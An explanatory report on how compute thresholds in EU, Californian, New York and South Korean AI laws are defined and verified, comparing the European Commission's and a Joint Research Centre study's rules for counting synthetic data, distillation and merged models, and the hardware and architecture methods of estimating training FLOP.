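# How regulators verify compute and training-cost thresholds for AI developers

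## What the thresholds are and what crossing one triggers

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, above which a law places duties on the model's developer. The European Union, South Korea and California have such thresholds in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties are similar. Broadly, the developer must examine the model for serious risks, publish or file certain documents, and report dangerous incidents. Nobody outside the company directly observes how much computation was used, and when a model builds on another company's work, even the developer may know only part of the total.

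### Training and how to count it

These models are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a model, a developer feeds it text split into tokens, which are short fragments of words. The model predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments produce a model that can write, translate or program.

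A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication in the format that computers use for numbers with a decimal point. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Chip makers use a similar unit, FLOP per second, for speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; on that analogy, FLOP per second is the speedometer reading. Legal commentary can confuse the two units. ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the Korean threshold in operations per second, although the figure is a total.

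Laws express these totals as powers of ten because the numbers are so large: 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. In a worked example, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the training compute for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of training text at roughly 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The worked examples also assume that an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, achieves half of its theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need a little over three weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and nearly eight months to reach 10^26.

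Developers train models in stages. Pre-training builds a model's general abilities using a large and varied set of data. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data to make it better at some task or better behaved. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which software or people score the model's attempts and training favours the ones that scored well. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, these later stages cost far less than pre-training. However, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) observe in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, that newer methods have blurred the boundaries between stages.

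Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Synthetic data, distillation and fine-tuning somebody else's model can all let a developer benefit from computation done in another company's data centre. An upstream developer is a company whose model or outputs others build on. A downstream modifier is a company that alters a model made elsewhere, and it may know little more about that model's history than an ordinary user.

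### Why legislators chose compute

A law aimed at the most capable models needs a way to identify them, ideally before anyone can use them. When the European Commission had to define which models count as general-purpose, it concluded that a precise list of abilities to test for was not feasible. It also wanted a test that is simple to check, because so many companies have to classify their own models.

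Compute offers such a test. A developer can estimate it before training begins, because a run of this size requires reserving chips in advance, and the EU AI Act's preamble relies on this point. Compute also tends to rise with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's prediction error and its scale: the error falls as compute, parameters and data grow together. Useful abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early models in the development of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic, then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Even so, the overall trend has been steady enough for a regulator to treat a very large training run as a sign of a very capable model.

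Training at this scale occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and a company that rents them out can know how many ran and for how long. Erben and colleagues point out that such third parties could potentially verify usage without seeing a developer's proprietary information. It is hard to imagine them doing the same for a test based on something like the quality of the training data. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. The Commission prefers compute to separate limits on the number of parameters and the quantity of data because it combines both in one figure.

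The main criticism is that a fixed threshold identifies capable models less well over time because algorithms improve. According to estimates in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, these improvements have been equivalent to doubling a developer's training budget about every nine months. Developers also now get much of their improvement outside pre-training, including from computation the model performs while answering a question. Erben and colleagues conclude that this has weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability.

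Neither work rejects thresholds for this reason. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, and Erben and colleagues would use one only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Both uses require someone to keep adjusting the threshold.

### The laws and their lines

The United States introduced the first working threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which required companies to report to the federal government on models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Existing laws differ in how much they rely on the compute threshold.

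The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which include any model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute, added up over every stage that counts, exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider (the party that places the model on the market) may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards that the provider has built or promised are not valid grounds for an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

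The lower European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is even less firm because it comes from the Commission's guidelines rather than the Act. The guidelines treat it as an indication that a model is general-purpose, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but only for models that generate language or that make images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. A separate test, the one-third rule, applies to companies that modify someone else's model. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

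The European Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that implements the rules for these providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

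California and New York include the threshold in their legal definitions of who is covered. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed an overhaul that Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as closely tracking California's act. The original bill combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold of $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version uses California's definition of covered models instead.

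According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the New York law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training that others can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one intending to use that much computing power. Apart from a few exceptions, such as qualifying academic research, the operation count determines whether a foundation model meets the definition, and a developer cannot avoid it by arguing that a particular model is harmless. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Polk notes that an office within the state's Department of Financial Services shares enforcement with the Attorney General,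 who announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. Illinois has enacted a comparable law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027 and adds independent safety audits.

In South Korea, a model can meet the compute threshold and still fall outside the rules. The AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Ministry of Science and ICT set the threshold at a cumulative 10^26 FLOP or more, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). ZwillGen notes that a model must also meet other conditions, including representing the state of the art. In *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, Asia News Network expects the thresholds to cover very few models.

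| Law and threshold | Status in December 2026 | Duties | Enforcer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: more than 10^23 FLOP, an indicative sign of a general-purpose model | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Keep technical documentation; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of training content (some relief for open-source models) | European Commission, through the AI Office | European Commission |
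| EU AI Act: more than 10^25 FLOP, a presumption of systemic risk | As above | The duties above without the open-source relief, and also: notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | European Commission, through the AI Office | European Commission |
| California SB 53: more than 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework (large developers); report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | California Attorney General | The Paypers |
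| New York RAISE Act: more than 10^26 operations | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases; large developers also register, publish a safety framework and file risk summaries | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | National Law Review |
| South Korea AI Basic Act: at least 10^26 FLOP, with further conditions | In force since 22 January 2026 | Run a risk-management plan; protect users throughout the system's life; report to the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT | Cooley |

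### Whether the European figure has moved

Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new act of the European Parliament if it no longer reflects the state of the art. It would do so through a delegated act, which amends details of an existing law. The Commission appears not to have used this power by early December 2026. In February an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended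 the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and made other changes, but the summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) includes no change to the threshold.

The July 2025 guidelines also appear to be unrevised. Mayer Brown dates them to 28 April 2026 in one passage and to 18 July 2026 in another, but both dates look like errors. The content the firm describes, including the 10^23 criterion, matches the 2025 text, and the official publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025.

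### What a regulator has to establish

Suppose a company trains a model partly on text that another company's model generated, and tells the Commission that its total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the European threshold. An official who doubts the figure first has to ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate that text. This is a legal question, and the company could get it wrong in good faith.

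The amount of computation used has to be measured. The developer can calculate its own share from its chips and training records, but another company holds the records for the rest. The official must also check whether the declaration is true and complete. The calculations may be correct for every training run the developer lists, but the list may omit a run on rented chips in another country. Repeating the calculations would not reveal the missing run, so the official needs evidence that the developer does not control.

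## Deciding which computation counts

The company that declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP has left out the computation used to generate its synthetic training text. The AI Act addresses this kind of computation only in its preamble. Under recital 111, the cumulative total covers work meant to make the model more capable before it is deployed, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as pre-training. The recital leaves open how far back a developer has to count the computation behind other companies' models and data.

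Two documents cover in detail which computation counts under European law. The European Commission published its counting rules in an annex to the July 2025 guidelines. Erben and colleagues proposed narrower rules in a study for the Joint Research Centre, which is advisory and does not represent the Commission's position. The two sets of rules agree on most items but differ on synthetic data.

### What the Commission counts

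The European Commission uses two counts of training compute. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the count includes only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, and the developer compares this figure with the 10^23 criterion. To find out whether a model has passed 10^25, the developer needs the cumulative figure, which includes more computation. The same model can therefore have two correct totals, so an official reading a declared figure has to know which one it is.

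For the cumulative figure, providers should as a general rule include all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples rather than an exhaustive list because training methods vary widely and change quickly. Some of the examples depend on the difference between training a model and running it. Training uses forward passes, which compute the model's predictions, and backward passes, which compute the adjustments to its parameters. Running a model to generate text uses only forward passes.

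A developer that trains on synthetic data the public cannot access must count the forward passes that generated the data, including those for samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. It must count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to arrive at those 10. The rule makes no exception for text from another company's model, so a developer that buys such text must still count the computation used to generate it.

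Existing weights count too. Weights are the values that a model's parameters have taken on during training. A developer can start from another model's weights, or merge several models by averaging theirs, and in both cases the total includes the computation that produced those weights. A developer that starts from a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24 of its own reaches 1.1 × 10^25, although it performed less than a fifth of the work. (Whether it then takes on a provider's duties is a separate question, which depends on the one-third rule.)

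The inherited part can be much larger than the part a developer adds. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters built a model for legal and tax work from the published weights of Qwen3.5-397B. The paper puts the cost of the chips for the final three-week training run at under $450,000. A cumulative count would add everything Qwen's makers spent training the original model.

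### What a provider may leave out

The European Commission also gives examples of computation that providers need not count toward the cumulative total, though it says these may change as the technology does. Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) are exempt because they only diagnose the model. Research is exempt if it helps the model only through what the staff learned from it, including failed attempts at generating synthetic data. Providers can also leave out the training of a distillation teacher and of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. They need not count the recalculation of intermediate results that the software deleted to save memory.

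Publicly accessible synthetic data is also exempt, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from the other text it collects from the internet. This exemption can remove a large share of the compute from the count. *It's All Training* (2026) reports all the chip time behind SYNTH, a public corpus of synthetic text, and the models trained on it. Generating text took 10,804 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) and training took 4,936, development runs included. Because the corpus is public, a developer that trains on it can leave out the compute used to generate it. If its makers had kept it private, they would have had to count the compute used to generate the text in the final corpus.

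SYNTH divides the compute used to generate its final corpus among the four models trained on it. The Commission has no rule for such a division. On a plain reading, every model trained on a private corpus must count all the compute used to generate it. This hardly matters at SYNTH's scale, since the final corpus took only about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP, but a large developer that reuses one private corpus for a family of models could have several models over the threshold as a result.

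Discarded samples can also be hard to distinguish from failed experiments. Suppose a developer generates five trillion tokens, finds the whole batch poor, rewrites the instructions and starts again. The first batch looks like a failed experiment and need not count. If the developer had picked out even a small part of it for training, the rest would look like discarded samples, and all five trillion tokens would count. The Commission's reasoning suggests testing whether the developer needed the rejected text to arrive at the text it used. An official could apply that test to a log of generation jobs, but not to a single total.

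The treatment of distillation is harder to defend as consistent. The model in the earlier example took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A developer that continues training from its weights has to count all of that compute, but one that trains a new student on its outputs counts none of it, even if the student ends up nearly as capable. The exemption covers only the teacher's training, however. The Commission does not list the forward passes that a teacher performs for its student among the exemptions, and under the general rule they should count because they contribute directly to what the student learns.

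### The narrower count in the Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues count computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the model that the developer finally deploys. In doubtful cases, they count a computation if it either directly updates those parameters or creates inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state.

Erben and colleagues illustrate the second question with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on the resulting move took only about 10^11 FLOP, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the computation. They include the search because the positions it produced were useful to AlphaGo Zero at that stage of its learning and would have been much less useful for training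 a different model.

Under the framework, a developer should also estimate its total compute twice, once from its chips and once from the size of the model and its data. The model is over the threshold if the geometric mean of the two estimates exceeds it. The developer need not track items that together make up less than 20% of the total.

| Computation | European Commission, cumulative count | Erben and colleagues |
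|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning the model | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic text, including rejected samples | Counts | Does not count if other models could reuse the text |
| Generating public synthetic text | Need not count | Does not count if other models could reuse the text |
| Training a teacher or reward model | Need not count | Does not count, unless the two models train each other |
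| Evaluations and failed experiments | Need not count | Does not count |
| Merging models by averaging weights | Training of all the merged weights counts | A shared base model counts once, plus the further training of each model |
| Building one model out of several existing ones, as its "experts" | Training of all the weights counts | Only the largest total among them counts |

The main reason for excluding synthetic text is that it can be reused. A developer can store it, sell it or train a different model on it, so Erben and colleagues regard generating it as creating a data set. They compare it to text written by people, which nobody counts towards a compute total. They also doubt that an auditor could tell which parts of a data set a model had written, let alone which model. And they do not want the rules to favour companies that buy synthetic data over companies that make their own.

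Rejected samples create a further difficulty. One developer may generate 10 answers and keep the best, while another generates 100 and keeps one. The same sentence in the training data can therefore take very different amounts of computation to produce, and no fixed rate per sample would be right for both developers. This is a good argument against estimating the figure from the finished data set, but a weaker one against the Commission's rule, because a developer that runs the generation itself can log all the text its model produces. The difficulty remains when somebody else runs the model.

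Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 names synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model's capabilities, and that it should therefore count towards the cumulative total. The Commission, which enforces the rules, took input from the same pool of experts when it wrote its guidelines and still included private synthetic data. A provider that followed the study on synthetic data would be relying on a proposal that the Commission did not adopt.

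#### The Tülu case

To test their rules on a real training method, Erben and colleagues work through Tülu 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters whose makers, the research institute AllenAI, published the details. One late stage of its training used direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. It went roughly as follows:

1. The developers collected prompts, and had both a pool of outside models and their own model answer them.
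2. Another capable model, such as GPT-4o, graded the answers, and the developers paired useful answers with less useful ones.
3. A fixed copy of their own model, the reference model, computed how probable it found each answer in a pair.
4. The model in training did the same, and the software adjusted its parameters according to the difference.

The study's rules exclude the computation used to produce the prompts, answers, grades and pairs, because another developer could train on them too. The rules include the computation used to produce the reference model's probabilities, even though it updates no parameters, because those probabilities are of no use for training any other model. Together with the training passes, this comes to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP for training the original model.

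The Commission's rule and the study's rule give practically the same figure here because this stage used so little synthetic data. It trained on about 150 million tokens. Even if a model of Tülu's own size had written all the answers, it would have had to write about 500 billion tokens to add 1% to the total. The case therefore shows how the rules sort the different items, but it does not show that the choice of rule is harmless.

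Although the stage used little computation, it raised the model's average score across a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues warn that such methods can greatly improve particular abilities that matter for systemic risk. They would therefore let the enforcement authority demand a detailed account of any technique, regardless of how much computation it used.

#### Where the study's rules strain

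The two questions are hard to apply to distillation. A teacher model can give a student model finished text or soft labels, which are the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Erben and colleagues exclude the computation used to produce reusable text but include the computation used to produce soft labels, because they consider soft labels specific to the student's training. Soft labels are specific in this way when the teacher responds to what the student has just written. But an unchanging teacher processing a fixed collection of documents produces the same probabilities whatever state the student is in, so a developer could store them and use them to train a second student. By the study's reasoning, these soft labels look much like synthetic text. Erben and colleagues list the attribution of distillation among their unsolved problems.

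Merging models can lead to double counting. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with another 1.5 × 10^24 each, and averages their weights. Counting the shared base once gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding up the full history of each version gives 1.5 × 10^25, because the base is counted twice. The study's rule, which counts it once, is clearly the sensible one. The Commission asks for the computation used to train the combined weights and does not mention shared bases, but it is hard to see why it would want the same operations counted twice.

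The study proposes a more lenient rule for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of several subnetworks. A developer can build these subnetworks from existing models. If ten models of 10^25 FLOP each are combined this way, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the largest single figure, 10^25, rather than the sum, 10^26, because the combination mostly uses abilities the parts already have. They admit that a developer could hide computation by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, and suggest returning to the sum if developers start doing this. Under the Commission's rule on existing weights, a developer would already have to count the sum.

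The 20% allowance has a similar weakness. It is based on measurement error. The two estimation methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and taking the geometric mean reduces this to about 1.18, which the paper rounds up. The paper argues that an error of this size is unimportant because thresholds distinguish models that differ tenfold in compute. That is reasonable for a model far from the threshold, but a developer close to it could use almost 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, leave a fifth of this untracked and report less than 10^25. The Commission accepts a 30% error margin in a provider's estimate, but this covers imprecision and does not permit providers to omit items they know about.

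### Whether a teacher's training should count

Both sets of rules leave out the computation used to train a teacher model. The research group Epoch AI argues, in an essay co-written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, that this understates what distilled models can do. It identifies three uses of computation in distillation: training the teacher, running the teacher to produce the student's training data, and training the student. Much of what the student can learn depends on the teacher's training, but current policies typically don't count that computation.

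An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the computation used to train BERT. A regulator who counted only the computation used to train DistilBERT itself would have taken it for a far weaker model. Distillation has since become common among leading developers. Meta, for instance, distilled the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger model, Behemoth.

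The complaint about running the teacher model applies less to Europe than to the United States. Epoch AI itself points out that the EU AI Act includes synthetic data generation and that President Biden's executive order did not. Generating this data can take considerable computation. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating it with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much computation as the model's pre-training, though Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case.

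It is hard to decide how much of the teacher's training computation to add. Erben and colleagues argue that if every company disclosed everything, a regulator would know how much computation went into training the teacher, but still couldn't work out how that computation had improved the data, or how the data had improved the student. Even if an experiment showed how much a teacher raised a student's test scores, nobody would know how to convert that gain into FLOP.

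Adding the whole figure would avoid the conversion, but if a teacher took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, every student that learned from it would be over the European threshold, including one small enough to run on a phone. Adding nothing would treat a student of the best model in the world like a student of a mediocre one. Any fraction in between would be arbitrary. Epoch AI does not propose one, and acknowledges that researchers poorly understand what each source of computation contributes. Its own published estimates of training compute leave out synthetic data generation.

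Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose counting the money and compute a developer put into a project, regardless of how much of a teacher's ability the student inherited. If the developer trained the teacher as part of the project, the teacher's training counts, and so do abandoned versions of the model. Casper and colleagues are concerned that companies will move work into whatever category is exempt. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs of under $6 million. That figure excluded the development of R1, a stronger model from which V3 was distilled, according to the paper.

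Casper and colleagues exempt models and data that a developer obtains free from others, partly because nobody can reliably trace their history. But they would suspend the exemption for anything the same developer had released recently, for example within six months before the project began. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, resume training it and count only the remaining computation. The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data has no such safeguard, so a developer could apparently publish its own synthetic data and leave out the computation used to generate it. Publishing would also give the data to competitors, which may be enough to deter developers.

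They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, to avoid discouraging it. Erben and colleagues oppose this because methods meant to make a model safer often also make it more capable. The Commission exempts safety tests but not safety training, which updates the model's parameters like any other training.

As a measure of effort, the project-wide count is harder to game than either European version. It is less suited to indicating how capable a particular model is, which is the threshold's purpose under Article 51. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, and using that power is probably a better way to deal with a distilled model that performs like its teacher.

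### One student, several totals

Suppose that the company in the opening example spent its 8 × 10^24 FLOP training a student, and that the text came from a teacher with 200 billion active parameters, meaning parameters that take part in processing each token. The teacher generated 10 trillion tokens. The company kept 1 trillion of them for training and did not publish any. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. The teacher's share is therefore:

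- for everything it generated, 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP
- for the tokens that the company kept, 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP

| Counting rule | Teacher's share | Total | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything generated (European Commission) | 4 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Only the tokens kept | 4 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
| No reusable synthetic text (Erben and colleagues) | 0 | 8 × 10^24 | No |

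Each row describes the same work by the company. The company's declared figure of 8 × 10^24 is arithmetically correct and follows the study's rule, but under the Commission's rule the model is presumed to have systemic risk. If the company had used a public data set of the same size and origin, the total under the Commission's rule would also have been 8 × 10^24.

Whether the company crosses the threshold depends on how much of the teacher's text it rejects. The company's own training leaves 2 × 10^24 FLOP before the threshold, which is enough for this teacher to generate 5 trillion tokens. A company that needs 1 trillion good tokens therefore stays within the limit only if it can use at least one in five of the tokens generated. If stricter quality control lowered that share, the same student would exceed the threshold.

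Even 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP may be too low. The teacher model has to process its instructions before it generates text, which also takes forward passes. If the instructions were as long as the answers and were processed again for each answer, they would add another 4 × 10^24. The company also needs some way to choose the best tenth of the text. Using a second model of the same size to grade all 10 trillion tokens would add 4 × 10^24 more, for a total of 2 × 10^25. The Commission exempts the training of auxiliary models but does not mention running them, so the general rule seems to include the grading.

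### When the teacher belongs to someone else

The company could easily do this calculation if it ran the teacher model on its own chips. Many developers instead use a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model on the owner's computers. They can count the tokens they receive and the tokens they keep, but the owner usually does not disclose how many active parameters the model has.

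In the example, the teacher's active parameter count determines whether the total reaches 10^25. With 10 trillion tokens generated, a teacher with 50 billion active parameters would bring the total to 9 × 10^24, and one with 500 billion would bring it to 1.8 × 10^25. The total reaches 10^25 at 100 billion. The student's developer would have to know whether the teacher has at least that many, and it can't determine this from the text it receives.

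The developer cannot even be sure that a single model produced all the answers. When Chen and colleagues compared their model with closed ones, they could not rule out that the providers were routing requests to different models without disclosing it. If a provider sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model, there is no single parameter count to multiply by. Some models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and the developer may not see all of it.

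Measuring the chips does not help either, because they are in the provider's data centre. Erben and colleagues note that the hardware-based method works only on machines the developer controls, which limits what a law can sensibly ask developers to include. The problem grows with the number of teacher models. For example, Ultrafeedback, a data set of graded answers, drew on 17 models, many of which are closed and have undisclosed compute.

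Casper and colleagues accept that developers often cannot know how much computation their queries used, and would have them make a reasonable estimate from the market price of computation. A developer can start from what it paid for the queries, but that amount also covers the provider's profit and idle machines, and reflects any discounts. If the developer in the example correctly estimated the teacher's share at 4 × 10^24, but knew the estimate could be off by a factor of three either way, it could only place its total between 9.3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25.

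## Estimating the total

Once a developer knows which activities count, it needs to estimate the compute each one used. It can base the estimate on its chips and how long they ran, or on the size of the model and the amount of training data. The European Commission accepts either method, or any other that is accurate enough.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

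training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training run achieves. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

Scheduling or billing records show the number of chips and the hours. The manufacturer's data sheet lists several peak speeds, because chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Halving the length roughly doubles the speed. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so the developer only has to use the peak that matches its utilisation figure. Some listed speeds assume sparse calculations, where the chip skips zeros, and using one of these for ordinary calculations can double the estimate. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) starts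 from Nvidia's sparse figure of 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per second for a rack of 72 chips, halves it for ordinary calculations and divides by 72, which gives 2.5 × 10^15 per chip.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four to establish. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20% to 60% for language models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% for large runs. Some recent runs are at or below the bottom of these ranges. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports pre-training utilisation of 21% when the run was steady, but 18% on average, because the system needed time to warm up after each restart.

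Utilisation also depends on the model's design. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared models with the same training compute according to the architecture formula. Those with 32 experts needed a median of 1.69 times as many chip-hours as those with one, and mean utilisation fell from 35.7% to 22.0%. An official who assumed 40% utilisation for a 32-expert model would estimate nearly twice its true compute.

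The developer also has to use the right measure of utilisation. Monitoring software often shows the share of time a chip is busy, which can be close to 100% while the chip runs at a third of its peak speed. Even an accurate count of operations can be too high for legal purposes if the software recalculates intermediate results to save memory. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) shows that this adds an extra forward pass. The chips therefore perform a third more operations than the Commission counts.

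### Counting from the model and its data

The architecture method needs no chip records. For a dense language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token:

- **Forward pass, 2 operations.** These are the same multiplication and addition as in generating text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used this count.
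- **Backward pass, 4 operations.** At each layer, the software works out how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass.

Updating the parameters also takes operations, but the software does this only once per large batch of tokens, so it adds very few operations per token.

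For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula uses only the active parameters, which can decide whether the model is over the threshold. *ÜberWeb* (2026) estimates 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Trinity Large, which has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the European threshold for systemic risk.

Frozen parameters, which the developer leaves unchanged while training others, need 4 operations per token instead of 6. The software doesn't calculate how to change them, but it still has to pass the error back through them. If a developer adds 10 billion trainable parameters to 70 billion frozen ones, each token takes 4 × 70 billion + 6 × 10 billion = 340 billion operations, compared with 480 billion if it trained everything. Frozen parameters need only 2 operations per token if nothing before them is being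 trained, because the error doesn't have to pass back through them.

The formula also ignores attention, the computation that compares tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues find that including it raises the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.06 × 10^25, or about 6%. The share can be much larger in small models. *ForgeTrain* (2026) puts it at 18.8% for a model with half a billion parameters and texts of 4,096 tokens.

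The European Commission tries to exclude cases where attention is a large part of the computation by limiting the formula to models with far more parameters than a twelfth of the text length in tokens. But any model with a billion parameters easily meets that condition, even in those cases. The Commission probably meant to compare text length with the width of the model's layers, as the derivation in the Megatron-LM paper does. That width is much smaller than the number of parameters.

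### Records and blind spots

| | Hardware method | Architecture method |
|---|---|---|
| Records needed | Type and number of chips, hours, number format and utilisation for each phase | Active and frozen parameters, tokens and text lengths for each phase, and a description of how the phases fit together |
| What it misses | Work on other companies' chips, such as a teacher model behind an API | Search and text generation during training, unless the developer adds them separately |
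| Other weakness | Cannot divide a chip's total between activities that ran on it together | Requires details of the model and data that developers often keep secret |

Epoch AI prefers counting operations to the hardware method, because outsiders using the hardware method usually have to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works with any training technique and reveals less about the model. They would accept cluster-wide averages instead of logs for each chip, since a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes.

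However, the two methods are often not independent. Developers commonly calculate utilisation by multiplying the operations per token, which they derive from the architecture, by the tokens processed per second and dividing by the chip's peak speed. Multiplying that figure by the peak speed and the chip time recovers the developer's original operation count. *Innata-0* (2026), for example, describes its utilisation figures as analytical estimates rather than hardware measurements. They are 25% or 31%, depending on whether the count includes a frozen component that only runs forward. An official checking the utilisation would need the model details that the hardware method was supposed to keep private.

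The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes both methods as valid but calls the architecture method more precise and often preferable. It suggests that firms could use the hardware method for a first assessment. As the brief describes it, the hardware method multiplies chip-days by peak speed and leaves out utilisation, so it gives an upper bound rather than an estimate.

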